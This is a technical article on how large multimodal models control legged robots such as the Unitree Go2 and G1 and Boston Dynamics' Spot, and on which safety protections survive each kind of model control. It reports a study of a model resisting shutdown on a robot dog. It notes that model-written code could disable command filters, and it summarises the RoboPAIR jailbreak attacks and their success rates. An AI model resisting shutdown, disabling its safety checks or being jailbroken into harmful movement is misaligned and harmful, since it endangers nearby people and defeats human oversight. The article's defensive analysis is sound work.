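# Security of legged robots controlled by large multimodal models

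## How a multimodal model comes to control a legged robot

Legged robots move by stepping instead of rolling. Most on sale are either four-legged "robot dogs", which companies use for inspection rounds and universities use for research, or humanoids with two legs and two arms. Their makers supply control software, and a person usually steers them with a handheld controller, a phone app or a purpose-written program. Developers now also connect these robots to multimodal models, which are large AI models that take in text, images and often sound and are not built for a particular robot or task. The model receives a user's spoken or typed request together with a camera image, and its output becomes the robot's next command.

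The security of a legged robot controlled by a multimodal model depends on what can influence the model's output, from the owner's wording to a sign on a wall, and on how the lower-level software handles a bad command. The amount of lower-level software varies greatly between robots.

Much of the research uses two robots from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, the Go2 and the G1. The Go2 is a robot dog with 12 driven joints, a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and voice control. Unitree's manual lists its top speed as 5 metres per second in the laboratory. The G1 is a humanoid, and its 29-joint version has seven joints in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist, according to *SENTINEL* (2025), a study of a language-driven controller for the robot. Spot, from the American company Boston Dynamics, is a robot dog for factories and power plants.

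### The control stack, from the motors up

A control stack is the set of software layers between a request to the robot and the current in its motors. The lowest layer looks after single joints. On the G1, a command to one motor consists of a target angle, a target speed, an extra torque, a stiffness and a damping value, as the developer documentation from Unitree lists them. A small control loop turns these into torque, the turning force at the joint. The usual rule, in the form that *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for the G1, is

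$$\tau = K_p(a - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where *a* is the target angle, *q* the measured angle and *q̇* the speed at which the joint is turning. The joint behaves like a spring with a brake on it. The first term pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second slows it down. In a test of learned walking on a real Go2, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), the stiffness was 25 and the damping 0.5. A joint at rest 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target would then get 2.5 newton-metres, and one already closing in at 2 radians per second would get 1.5. On the G1 this loop runs 200 times a second.

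The joint loop does not track whether the robot is upright, so something else has to supply target angles that keep it upright. Most wheeled robots do not need this kind of control. A four-wheeled cart, for example, stays standing when its motors lose power. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft safety standard for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled robots that balance.

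A legged robot needs control even to stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns developers that abruptly cutting Spot's motor power makes the robot drop, and recommends a command that sits it down first. The G1's last resort is a damping mode that is always available but does not keep the robot balanced. A check that switches the robot off whenever a command is doubtful can therefore be safe on a cart but hurt someone standing next to a humanoid.

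The target angles come from the locomotion policy, the program that turns a desired walking speed and direction into joint movements. Today it is often a small neural network that engineers train in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which many simulated copies of the robot try out movements and the training program rewards the ones that follow the desired speed without falling. These networks are far smaller than language models. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes one for the Unitree Go1, an older robot dog, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons and about 164,000 connections between them. It learned to issue 50 sets of joint targets a second, but the real robot walked more stably when the experimenters raised the rate to 100. A policy of this type typically works from joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt and rotation of the body. It receives no images or text, so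 if the speed command leads into a glass door, the policy will walk the robot into it.

The maker's programming interface, the set of functions that outside programs may call, sits above the policy. Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* documents a G1 movement command that sets forward, sideways and turning speed. The command expires after one second unless the developer asks for continuous movement, which Unitree advises using with caution. A related function reduces excessive speeds to the allowed range. Other functions switch between modes such as sitting, standing, walking and running, but the robot rejects most switches while moving.

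Developers can also bypass the G1's built-in controller by using debugging mode, in which the controller exits completely and their own program controls each motor individually. Spot is more restrictive. Its interface accepts commands to sit, stand, right itself or move at a given speed. A program must first obtain a "lease" on the robot and then keep checking in. If it stops checking in, Spot turns its motors off. Control of individual joints is experimental and needs a special licence, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*.

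Navigation software uses the movement functions to get the robot from one place to another. Spot, for instance, keeps a grid of the ground around it in which walls and platforms higher than 40 centimetres count as obstacles. The user's app and the maker's cloud services sit above navigation, and at this level the robot is like any other networked computer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the Go2's components: a motor controller, a main processor, an optional Nvidia computer for heavier AI work, speech modules, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a mobile-phone link, and USB and debugging ports. The Go2 also has a phone app and cloud services that tie each robot to an owner's account. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts*, programs that use Spot's services can run on a tablet, a laptop, a computer mounted on its back or a cloud server, and can connect over any network that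 reaches the robot. A multimodal model usually connects the same way, as another program on the network.

### Four levels at which a model can take over

A control interface is the level at which a model connects to the robot. The most thorough comparison of interfaces so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from five companies on the same tasks at different levels, using simulated robots that included the Go2 and the G1.

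| Control interface | What the model puts out | What drives the joints between two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Torques or forces, step by step | Nothing: the simulator stands still |
| Written controller | A Python program that maps sensor readings to joint commands | That program |
| Self-trained policy | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The network that comes out of the training |
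| Speed commands | Forward, sideways and turning speed | A ready-made locomotion policy |

In the first row, the experimenters paused the simulator while the model worked out each output, because the models are far too slow to control the robot in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control takes roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A falling robot would hit the floor long before the second command. The direct-control results are therefore an upper bound, showing what the models could do if they answered in time. No model has balanced a real Go2 this way.

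Direct control mostly failed, even with the clock stopped. The two tasks were to get up from a collapsed position and to stay balanced from an upright start. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced but could not stand it up.

Controllers written by the models did much better, because a finished program runs at full speed without the model. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview wrote controllers that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers about as good. These successes are fragile. The models could try again after each failure, with the robot reset in between, and only a few ever achieved a robust balance on the first attempt. When the experimenters also let the Go2 start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

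No model got the G1 to stand up from a collapsed pose in any trial, though Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4 at balancing it from an upright start.

For the self-trained policies, each model had four hours and a graphics processor, and could freely change the reward and the training environment. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 trained the best policies. The stronger models did reasonably well at making the Go2 stand, but again all of them failed on the G1. By default, the set-up ran up to 32 simulated robots in parallel and capped the network at 200,000 parameters. That cap is large enough for a network like the Go1's, but the training was on a very small scale compared with the robot makers', which may have contributed to the G1 failures along with the models' own limitations.

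With speed commands, the model no longer needs any information about the robot's joints. It periodically receives a picture from the front camera and outputs three speeds. Berman and colleagues set eleven tasks for the simulated Go2, including walking to a marked table, getting through a maze, finding a hidden ball and returning to the start from memory. On a scale from 0 to 100, Mythos Preview scored 54 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40 regardless of its reasoning budget.

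The models struggled because they lost track of where they were. Adding a compass reading as text to each picture raised the score of every configuration tested, while depth colouring and a crosshair had almost no effect. In one task, the model had to plan a whole route through an L-shaped hallway from a map, without a camera. Mythos Preview did this well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty.

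A model turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, and up to a minute or more with reasoning switched on. On a G1 with its normal settings, a speed command would have expired many seconds before the next one arrived. The developer can either accept a robot that walks in short bursts or switch on continuous movement, which keeps the robot following its last command while the model processes an image that is already out of date. At one metre per second, the robot would travel ten metres during a ten-second turn.

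The models in this comparison are no longer the newest. In November 2026, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, put current models in control of a simulated G1 on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises each task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) lists further successes of general-purpose models from the past year. Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, and OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. The July finding that frontier models cannot control a humanoid without a ready-made policy may soon be out of date, if it isn't already.

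### On the real Go2

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a physical Go2 in an office. These runs were informal and too few to calculate success rates, but they show what the performance scored in simulation looks like on a real robot.

In one test, the robot started with its back to an overturned table, marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 metres) away. It had to walk to within a metre of the table. All the models turned the robot until the table came into view and then set off. Many stopped too early. Older ones missed the table, and some kept reporting that they were getting closer while the robot walked away from it. With Grok 4.1 Fast in control, the robot happened to face a glass door that reflected the table. The model mistook the reflection for the table and sent the robot towards the door, and the experimenters stopped it just in time.

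Opus 4.6 had a similar accident with the crosshair switched on. The model judged that a small trash can right in front of the robot was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way. The Go2 walked into the can, caught a leg on it, and dragged it for a couple of metres before the experimenters intervened. In a busier corridor, with estimated depth overlaid on the picture in colour, the model turned towards the plants and the water cooler instead of the open floor. No model completed a full loop of the office hallways with any of the aids or set-ups tried. They missed openings or judged a turn complete too early, and usually went back the way they had come.

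In each of these failures, the robot's gait worked throughout and it did not fall, but its destination was wrong. Nobody was attacking the robot in these tests. In the case of the glass door, an accidental reflection was enough to redirect it.

Besides steering a robot, a model can write the software that connects to it. Anthropic tested this use in Project Fetch. In the first phase, in August 2025, eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams, one with Claude and one without, and tried to make a Go2 fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude finished the shared tasks in about half the time. That team also nearly ran its robot into the other team after telling it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Claude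 Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to the robot on its own.

Ten months later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Opus 4.7 a laptop connected to the robot and no human help with the programming. The model had to connect to the camera and the lidar, write a program for steering the robot by hand, track the robot's path, detect the ball and fetch it. It made three attempts. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it needed 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, against 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It took 12 minutes 7 seconds to complete all five tasks before the fetching, which had taken the team with Claude 264 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since the people were beginners, but the improvement over Opus 4.1, which got stuck at the first step, does not depend on the human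 teams.

Opus 4.7 did not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball, into position to knock it back, but then pushed it with too little control. Controlling the ball takes quick corrections based on the effect of each push, and the program did not make them well enough. Neither human team had managed this part autonomously, though a more experienced researcher later did.

A researcher approved the model's commands throughout, as well as each move to the next task. Ilie and colleagues do not report whether the researcher rejected anything, so we cannot tell how much that approval contributed to a day without accidents. None of the tasks required the model to develop its own gait. The second phase did show that a general-purpose model can work out for itself how to communicate with a commercial robot dog. The beginners without Claude had still not managed this step by their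 lunch break, and the organisers gave them a hint for it.

### Adding a model and replacing a layer

The commercial arrangements of late 2026 include two ways of using a model, and the difference matters for safety. A developer can add a model on top of the maker's software, where it does the job of the person with the tablet and all the layers below keep working. Or the developer can replace one of those layers with a model, which also removes the old layer's other functions, such as limiting speeds, unless somebody rebuilds them.

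Spot with Google's Gemini Robotics models is a clear example of adding a multimodal model to a robot's existing software. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration, begun at a 2025 hackathon, in which the robot tidied a living room from written instructions. The engineers gave Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 a fixed set of "tools", small scripts that translate the model's requests into calls to Spot's programming interface. With these tools, the model could have the robot go to a location, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it and put it down, but it could not request anything else. Spot's own software handled the walking, the route and the arm, and reported back to the model in plain sentences, for example that the robot could not pick something up with its hand full. Boston Dynamics calls the demonstration experimental, but it already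 sells a visual inspection product that uses the next version, ER 1.6.

The current version, ER 2, has been open to developers since July 2026. It accepts text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model description (2026). Text is enough to control a robot because it can name a function for other software to run. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) show the model using Spot's navigation and arm functions to fetch a snack in response to a conversational request. They also say the model can plan its next step while the robot is still moving, which would remove some of the long pauses in Anthropic's tests.

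OpenMind's *OM1* is an open-source counterpart, a software platform for robots built around language models, with support for the Go2 and the G1. In its introductory example, one program labels what the camera sees, the labels go to a language model as text, and the model returns commands for movement, speech and facial expression. The developer can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, or run one locally. OM1 too is an addition to the robot's existing control system. It is designed for robots with a high-level interface that accepts commands such as "run" or a set of speeds, and it leaves balance to the maker. However, which requests a robot carries out or refuses now depends on the language model its owner has chosen.

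Figure, an American maker of humanoids, has gone furthest in replacing hand-written control code with neural networks. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a stack of three purpose-built networks rather than a general chat model. The top one interprets the scene and the spoken request, the middle one turns camera, touch and joint data into target positions for the whole body 200 times a second, and the bottom one, with 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure shows the robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without help. The bottom network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Engineers could read that code line by line and find where it limited a force, but nobody can read 10 million parameters that way.

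Google uses one model to plan tasks and another to control the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents Gemini Robotics 2 as Google's first model to control an entire humanoid. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning one trained to map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, and it can make Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walk, reach and grasp. The planning model, ER 2, breaks the user's request into steps and passes them to Gemini Robotics 2. Any developer can use ER 2, but only early-access partners can use Gemini Robotics 2 so far.

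Of the four interfaces in Anthropic's comparison, only speed commands leave the locomotion layer in place; the other three replace it. A model that writes code could in principle switch from speed commands to one of the others without a redesign of the robot. To do so, it would need the joint-control licence on Spot, or the debugging mode that the G1's maker provides for developers. Project Fetch did not test whether a model would look for such a route when the ordinary functions were inadequate, and the only barrier described in that experiment was a researcher reading the commands before they ran.

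## The protections that conventional control software provides and a model can remove

Most robots in daily use run commands without a person checking each one first. They rely instead on limits their makers built into the software and hardware to guard against clumsy driving, crashed programs and dropped connections. These limits also restrain a model, as long as its commands still pass through them.

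### What the ordinary software prevents

The simplest protection is to limit programs to a short list of commands, such as those Boston Dynamics provides for making Spot sit, stand and walk. Most of these have only a few adjustable values. There is no command for kicking a leg at someone, so a careless or hostile program can't trigger one. The Chinese maker Agibot protects only part of its A2 humanoid this way. According to Agibot's *7.1 Motion Control Section*, the legs accept only walking speeds by default, while the arm and neck joints are open to direct control. This makes it harder for a bad program to topple the robot, but does little to stop the program from swinging the robot's arms.

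Speed limits reduce the harm when something goes wrong. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) gives three settings for manual driving: 0.5, 0.9 (the default) and 1.6 metres per second. Spot weighs 32.7 kilograms with its battery, so its kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared) is about 42 joules at the fastest setting and 4 at the slowest. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates 225 joules for a 50-kilogram robot dog at 3 metres per second, enough to injure someone severely. Agibot's A2 Lite has a fixed speed range instead of a choice of settings. Its edition of *7.1 Motion Control Section* allows up to 0.8 metres per second forwards, 0.3 backwards and 0.25 sideways.

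Limits on joint angle and torque protect the robot's mechanics and anyone in its way. Software caps the torque in Spot's optional arm at 90 newton-metres in the shoulder and 23 in the wrist.

Obstacle avoidance keeps the robot from walking into things. Spot uses five pairs of depth cameras and by default tries to stay about 7.5 centimetres clear of nearby objects. The operator can widen this margin by up to 50 centimetres. Boston Dynamics warns that the system may miss moving obstacles, or objects that stay in its blind areas, mainly at the rear corners. It also steers only the body and legs, so an extended arm can still hit something, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025). On the Go2, obstacle avoidance is on by default, but the user can switch it off.

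Legged robots also need software to handle slips and falls. Spot takes very quick steps to recover from a slip. If it falls anyway, it immediately cuts power to its motors so its legs don't thrash or stay stiff against whatever they touch. The *GO2 User Manual* from the German distributor MYBOTSHOP describes a button that makes the Go2 stand up after a fall.

Conventional control software also limits who can command the robot. Spot's manual assumes a trained operator and excludes use in homes, and a security paper from Boston Dynamics (2024) treats authorised use as a basic requirement for a robot. A model weakens this protection even when the login works correctly. The robot checks the credentials of the program that connects to it, and that program passes on the commands the model generates. A visitor's request and the owner's therefore reach the robot under the same credentials, unless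 the integrator (whoever connects the model to the robot) adds a check on who is speaking.

A person may also be unable to override a misbehaving program with the handheld controller. According to Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021), which covers an older robot dog, if someone uses the controller while a program is sending movement commands, the robot carries out both, which may make it unstable. Once a program controls the joints directly, the controller stops working.

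Conventional software also behaves much the same way from one run to the next, so engineers can test it. Spot's "Autowalk" missions replay a route that an operator recorded, with fixed actions along the way. An engineer who watches the robot complete a mission a few times has good reason to expect the same result later. A multimodal model instead chooses its actions from each new image, and its choices can differ even when the request is the same.

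Adding a language model above a robot's control software can invalidate earlier tests of that software. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, Berman and colleagues put language models in charge of MolmoAct, a VLA model for robot arms. The language model could accept, adjust or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On 40 standard kitchen-style tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. The strongest language models helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Either way, MolmoAct's own test results no longer predict how the combined system will behave.

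The watchdog stops the robot when its controller stops sending messages. Spot sits down after three seconds without contact from its controller and turns its motors off after eight. The A2 Lite stops stepping after half a second without a speed command in its navigation mode, and the G1's one-second limit on speed commands works the same way. Without these timers, a robot whose controlling program has crashed could keep walking.

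Swapping the controller is enough to lose this protection, even without AI. MYBOTSHOP's manual includes an experimental set-up for driving the Go2 from a Steam Deck, a handheld games console, and warns that the robot may keep moving or not stop immediately if the connection is lost or slow.

A watchdog also checks only that messages arrive, and developers have a reason to bypass it because models are slow. Suppose a helper program repeats the model's last speed command ten times a second while the model works on the next one. The robot receives a steady stream of valid commands and walks smoothly, but if the model crashes, the stream continues and the watchdog never trips. Boston Dynamics recommends sending short commands repeatedly so that the robot stops when the sender fails. With a model, this works only if the helper stops repeating a command once the model's last decision is too old.

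### Limits in metal, firmware and replaceable software

How easily a program can remove a protection depends on how it is implemented, and mechanical protections are the hardest to remove. Every joint of Spot's arm except the gripper has a clutch that slips when the torque gets too high, so no software can raise the maximum force the arm can exert in a steady push. The gripper has only a software limit of 11 newton-metres.

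Firmware, the low-level software stored in components such as motor drives, offers only limited protection. According to a Unitree joint-motor manual, the motor's own control loop is designed only to deliver the requested torque, whether or not that keeps the robot upright.

On the Unitree robots, a developer can also replace the balancing software that runs above the firmware. MYBOTSHOP warns that low-level control of the Go2 bypasses the balancing safeguards entirely, and that an unsupported robot can fall or damage its joints.

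Spot keeps more limits in place at this level. According to Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)*, when developers use the licensed joint interface, the robot caps the requested joint positions and loads at its own limits, and its firmware tracks the resulting torque. Every command must have an end time, to prevent runaway movement. The developer can also set a maximum joint speed, and the robot enters a safety state if any joint exceeds it. This speed limit is optional, and the program has to resend it with every update. Developers have to do more of the checking themselves on Agibot's X2 humanoid. Agibot's *5.1.9 Joint Control* tells programmers to check that joint angles are within the safe range before sending a command, because exceeding it may damage the robot.

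The next table applies these differences to the ways of connecting a model. Direct joint control, controllers written by the model and policies trained by the model share a row because all three replace the maker's locomotion layer. A particular robot may keep more or fewer protections than its row shows.

| Control interface | Protections that survive | Protections that depend on the integrator | Protections that are gone |
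|---|---|---|---|
| Named skills | Balance, speed and joint limits, obstacle avoidance for the body, fall handling | Which skills exist, how far each can go, who may give requests | Repeatable choice of actions |
| Speed commands | Balance, top speed, joint limits, fall handling | Obstacle avoidance, expiry of old commands, who may give requests | Fixed routes, repeatable behaviour |
| Program code with the maker's full movement interface | Balance in the normal walking modes, joint limits | Speed setting, obstacle avoidance, watchdog, software stop | Short command list, testing of the program before use |
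| Joint commands | Limits in the motors and mechanics | Joint ranges and speeds, watchdog, response to a fall | The maker's balance control, walking-speed limits and obstacle avoidance |
| VLA model controlling the whole body | Limits in the motors and mechanics | Collision avoidance, force limits, a separate balance controller | The maker's balance control, where the model does the balancing |

A wired emergency stop belongs in the second column of every row, provided that someone has fitted one.

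The last row is the least settled. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the model controls a humanoid, including its balance. For a related model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google DeepMind recommends layers of protection: a reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety functions. The company evaluated On-Device mainly on stationary two-armed robots and says the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside the model's current scope. An integrator who uses On-Device on a walking robot has to supply these layers and the evidence that they work.

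### Why code reaches further than speed commands

The speed-command and program-code rows differ in what happens to the model's output. With speed commands, a small program written by the integrator reads three numbers from the model, passes them to the robot's movement function, and ignores anything else the model writes. Even an attacker with complete control over the model can then choose only a speed and a direction within the allowed range. That may be enough to make the robot hit someone, but the attacker can't change the range.

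When the model writes code that is then run, that code can call every function open to the program unless the integrator restricts it. On the G1, the interface that accepts speeds also has a function that sets the top speed in running mode to between 1 and 3 metres per second. Another function makes movement commands continuous by disabling their one-second expiry. A third switches the motors to zero torque, with no balance control, although Unitree blocks most mode changes while the robot is moving. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces* describes a single programming interface for the company's walking robot that includes movement, the switch for obstacle avoidance, the software emergency stop and the function for resuming after an emergency stop.

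The code also runs on a computer with access to files, a network and other programs. If a command filter runs on the same computer under the same user account, the model's code may be able to edit the filter's settings or shut it down. This can happen even if the model isn't hostile, because during a task it may handle a refused command as an error to fix, like a wrong password or a missing file.

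Berman and colleagues conclude from their comparison that developers and testers should treat the level of access as a core part of the system, since small changes in tools can greatly change what a model can do. A safety test done with speed commands is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is on the same robot with a programming environment.

Integrators can restore some of this protection by running the model's code under a restricted account and passing its requests through a separate program that accepts only a few functions. Manufacturers' restrictions, such as Agibot's closed leg interface and Spot's licence requirement for joint control, also help by blocking routes that the model's code could otherwise use. But Spot's licence applies to the robot, so once a laboratory has obtained it for its own experiments, the requirement no longer blocks the model's code on that robot.

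### How far the robot walks between decisions

Some protections have to stay below the model simply because the model is too slow. Anthropic's tests put models without extended reasoning at about 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second. The distance *d* that a robot covers between two decisions is its speed *v* divided by the number of decisions per second *f*. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second,

$$d = \frac{v}{f}, \qquad \frac{1}{0.4} = 2.5\ \text{m}, \qquad \frac{1}{0.2} = 5\ \text{m}.$$

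So the robot walks 2.5 to 5 metres before the model can issue a new command. If a person steps into its path just after the camera takes a picture, they first appear in the next picture, and the model reacts a full interval after that. By then the robot could have walked 5 to 10 metres.

At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, Spot travels 4 to 8 metres between the model's decisions. In a June data sheet, Boston Dynamics (2026) gives the range of the robot's terrain sensing as 4 metres. At full speed, Spot could therefore cross all the ground its sensors covered at one decision before the model made the next. At the slow setting of 0.5 metres per second, it travels 1.25 to 2.5 metres between decisions, which is still too far in a corridor with people in it. To keep a robot moving at 1 metre per second from travelling more than half a metre between decisions, the model would have to make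 two decisions a second, five to ten times the measured rate.

Something faster must therefore handle obstacles, and existing controllers are easily fast enough. In 2026, *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* tested one on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, while a person steered the robot remotely. The controller's safety filter ran 2,000 times a second, so a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel half a millimetre between runs.

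A slow model does not usually make a robot fall if onboard software controls the robot's balance. Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot dog miss a foot placement on stairs and tumble. That danger would arise if the delayed link carried the leg movements. Spot works out its own steps on stairs, and Boston Dynamics gets the best results there when operators do not intervene. If only a speed command arrives late, a collision is more likely than a fall.

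### Stopping a machine that balances

On most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power. An integrator can use the same function on Spot by wiring a stop button to a connector on the robot's back. Pressing the button removes power from all the motors. The robot responds within 200 milliseconds and comes to rest within a metre on flat ground. At full speed, it travels up to 32 centimetres of that metre before the stop takes effect.

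After an emergency stop, Spot can no longer stand or balance, so it sinks down on a level floor and may tip over on a slope or staircase. If it has an arm, Boston Dynamics designed the arm to collapse from whatever position it is in, because a stiff arm could flail about or keep the robot from settling. Operators should allow at least 1.2 metres of clear space in front of and behind the robot, and 2 metres on each side. The company tells them not to use the emergency stop for routine stopping, and only to use it when they can see the robot and everything around it.

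The RBQ, a robot dog made by the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has two kinds of stop. According to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a button at the rear puts all the joints into high damping, so they resist movement and the robot may settle to the floor. A button in the app cuts the motor power. The legs do not lock when the power is off, and the robot can keep sliding or rolling on stairs or a slippery floor.

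A controlled stop keeps the motors running until the robot reaches a position it can hold without them. Spot, for example, can sit down first. If an automatic stop is due while Spot is on a staircase, for example because it has lost its connection, it first tries to walk off the stairs and overrides other movement commands to do so. Boston Dynamics therefore tells people to keep at least two metres away from the bottom of any staircase the robot is using. The emergency stop on Unitree's A2 robot dog (a different robot from Agibot's A2 humanoid) also lowers the body in a controlled way, according to MYBOTSHOP's *A2 User Manual*.

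A humanoid has further to fall than a four-legged robot and only two feet to stand on. *SafeFlow* (2026) tested an alternative to switching the robot off, using a real G1 that turned typed descriptions into movements. When the experimenters asked for a double backflip, a software gate rejected the motion before it reached the controller. The robot returned to standing and then continued with the next request. This works only while the robot is still able to stand from its current position. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes that software should monitor whether the robot can stop safely as it moves.

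Models can also stop a robot on their own. Hansen and Xu found that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear. This could help because conventional obstacle avoidance, such as Spot's, may miss moving obstacles. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the stopping behaviour of the company's robotics models as ongoing research, not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. Spot's wired stop is rated at 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one per century of continuous operation, while no comparable figure exists for a model's judgement that a person is too close.

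### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

A language model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (February 2026). Whatever the reason for this behaviour, the model's code should not be able to change, delay or reverse the robot's stop function.

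Spot's software stop meets this condition only if the integrator sets it up carefully. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes outside programs, called "endpoints", that must keep checking in with the robot. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the endpoint must return the correct answer, which shows that the program is responding. The robot stops if any endpoint misses its deadline or requests a stop. The firmware itself verifies communication with one specially designated endpoint.

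None of this helps if the only endpoint is the program that runs the model, because the program would then be the only check on itself. A long deadline also weakens the protection, and the designated endpoint can have one of up to 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours. Since version 3.3 of its software, Spot can also operate without any endpoints. Tampering is harder while the robot is walking, because changing the list of endpoints then makes it cut its motor power. A program therefore can't remove a person's stop button and keep the robot walking.

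A better arrangement gives a person their own emergency-stop endpoint. For outdoor tests with Spot, UW Robot Learning (2023), a university robotics group, requires the operator's tablet to work as an emergency stop even when a program is controlling the robot. It also requires at least two people to be present.

The wired stop is even more independent, because its signal doesn't pass through a network or through any computer that the model can use. But it exists only on robots whose owners have fitted it, and a plain cap on the connector disables it. Once someone releases the button, a program can also switch the motors back on, so the operator should keep it pressed until the model's program has ended.

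Both of these can leave the robot without power in a bad position, so the controlled stop needs the same independence. This is fairly easy when the model sends speed commands, because the maker's controller is still running beneath it and can sit the robot down. On a G1 in debugging mode, that controller has exited, along with its sitting and damping functions. The integrator then has to supply a second balance controller that the model cannot alter, or accept that the only independent way to stop the robot is to let it fall.

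## Requests that talk the model into harmful movement

Unlike a handheld controller, which sends the robot every command its user enters, a multimodal model may refuse a harmful request because its developer trained it to. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model complies anyway, which on a robot produces a harmful movement instead of forbidden text.

### How jailbreaking a robot differs from jailbreaking a chatbot

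A jailbreak of a robot must produce a harmful command that the robot can execute, whereas a jailbreak of a chatbot only has to produce forbidden text. The command must use functions that exist in the robot's programming interface, and it must suit the robot's surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks, calls this requirement "policy executability".

Robots have some accidental protection against jailbreaks written for chatbots. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested existing chatbot jailbreaks on models that control robots, and most of them failed. Some clashed with the standing instructions that tell the model to act as a robot's assistant. Others overcame the model's restraint but produced only threatening language, with no movement.

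Attackers also benefit because the danger of a movement command depends on the robot's surroundings. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse to give bomb-making instructions in every conversation, because the text is dangerous wherever it appears. But an order to walk forward that is harmless in an empty hall becomes dangerous when someone is standing in the way. A model or filter that checks only the wording misses this danger, so the model has to identify it from the scene.

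The attacker needs no special access. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who talks to the robot as any other user would and does not know which model it runs. Knowing the robot's functions helps, because the attacker can test requests on a copy of the model first.

### RoboPAIR and the Go2

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, built RoboPAIR, a program that rewords harmful requests automatically and checks whether the resulting commands would run on the robot. They tested it on three systems that differed in how much the attacker knew:

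- Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia whose internals are public. It wrote driving plans for short video clips, and no car moved.
- The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and the system's design but could not alter the lower-level software.
- The Go2 with its built-in voice assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5. The attacker could only talk to it.

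The experimenters tested each method on the Jackal and the Go2 with the same seven tasks: finding or reaching a place to set off a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, searching for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden zone, watching people covertly and colliding with someone. Each task had five trials, so each method had 35 attempts on each robot. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that met the experimenters' definition of success.

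Direct requests that openly stated the harmful purpose succeeded in 1 of 35 attempts on the Jackal, while RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35. An older rewording program designed for chatbots succeeded in only 5, partly because the commands it obtained used the planner's functions incorrectly. On Dolphins, direct requests succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts, all on the task of driving through a stop sign, and RoboPAIR again succeeded in all 35.

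On the Go2, an attempt counted only if the robot physically carried out the action.

| Kind of request to the Go2 | Successes in 35 attempts |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 3 |
| Second request after a refusal, with fewer details | 34 |
| Fixed, hand-written jailbreak wording | 31 |
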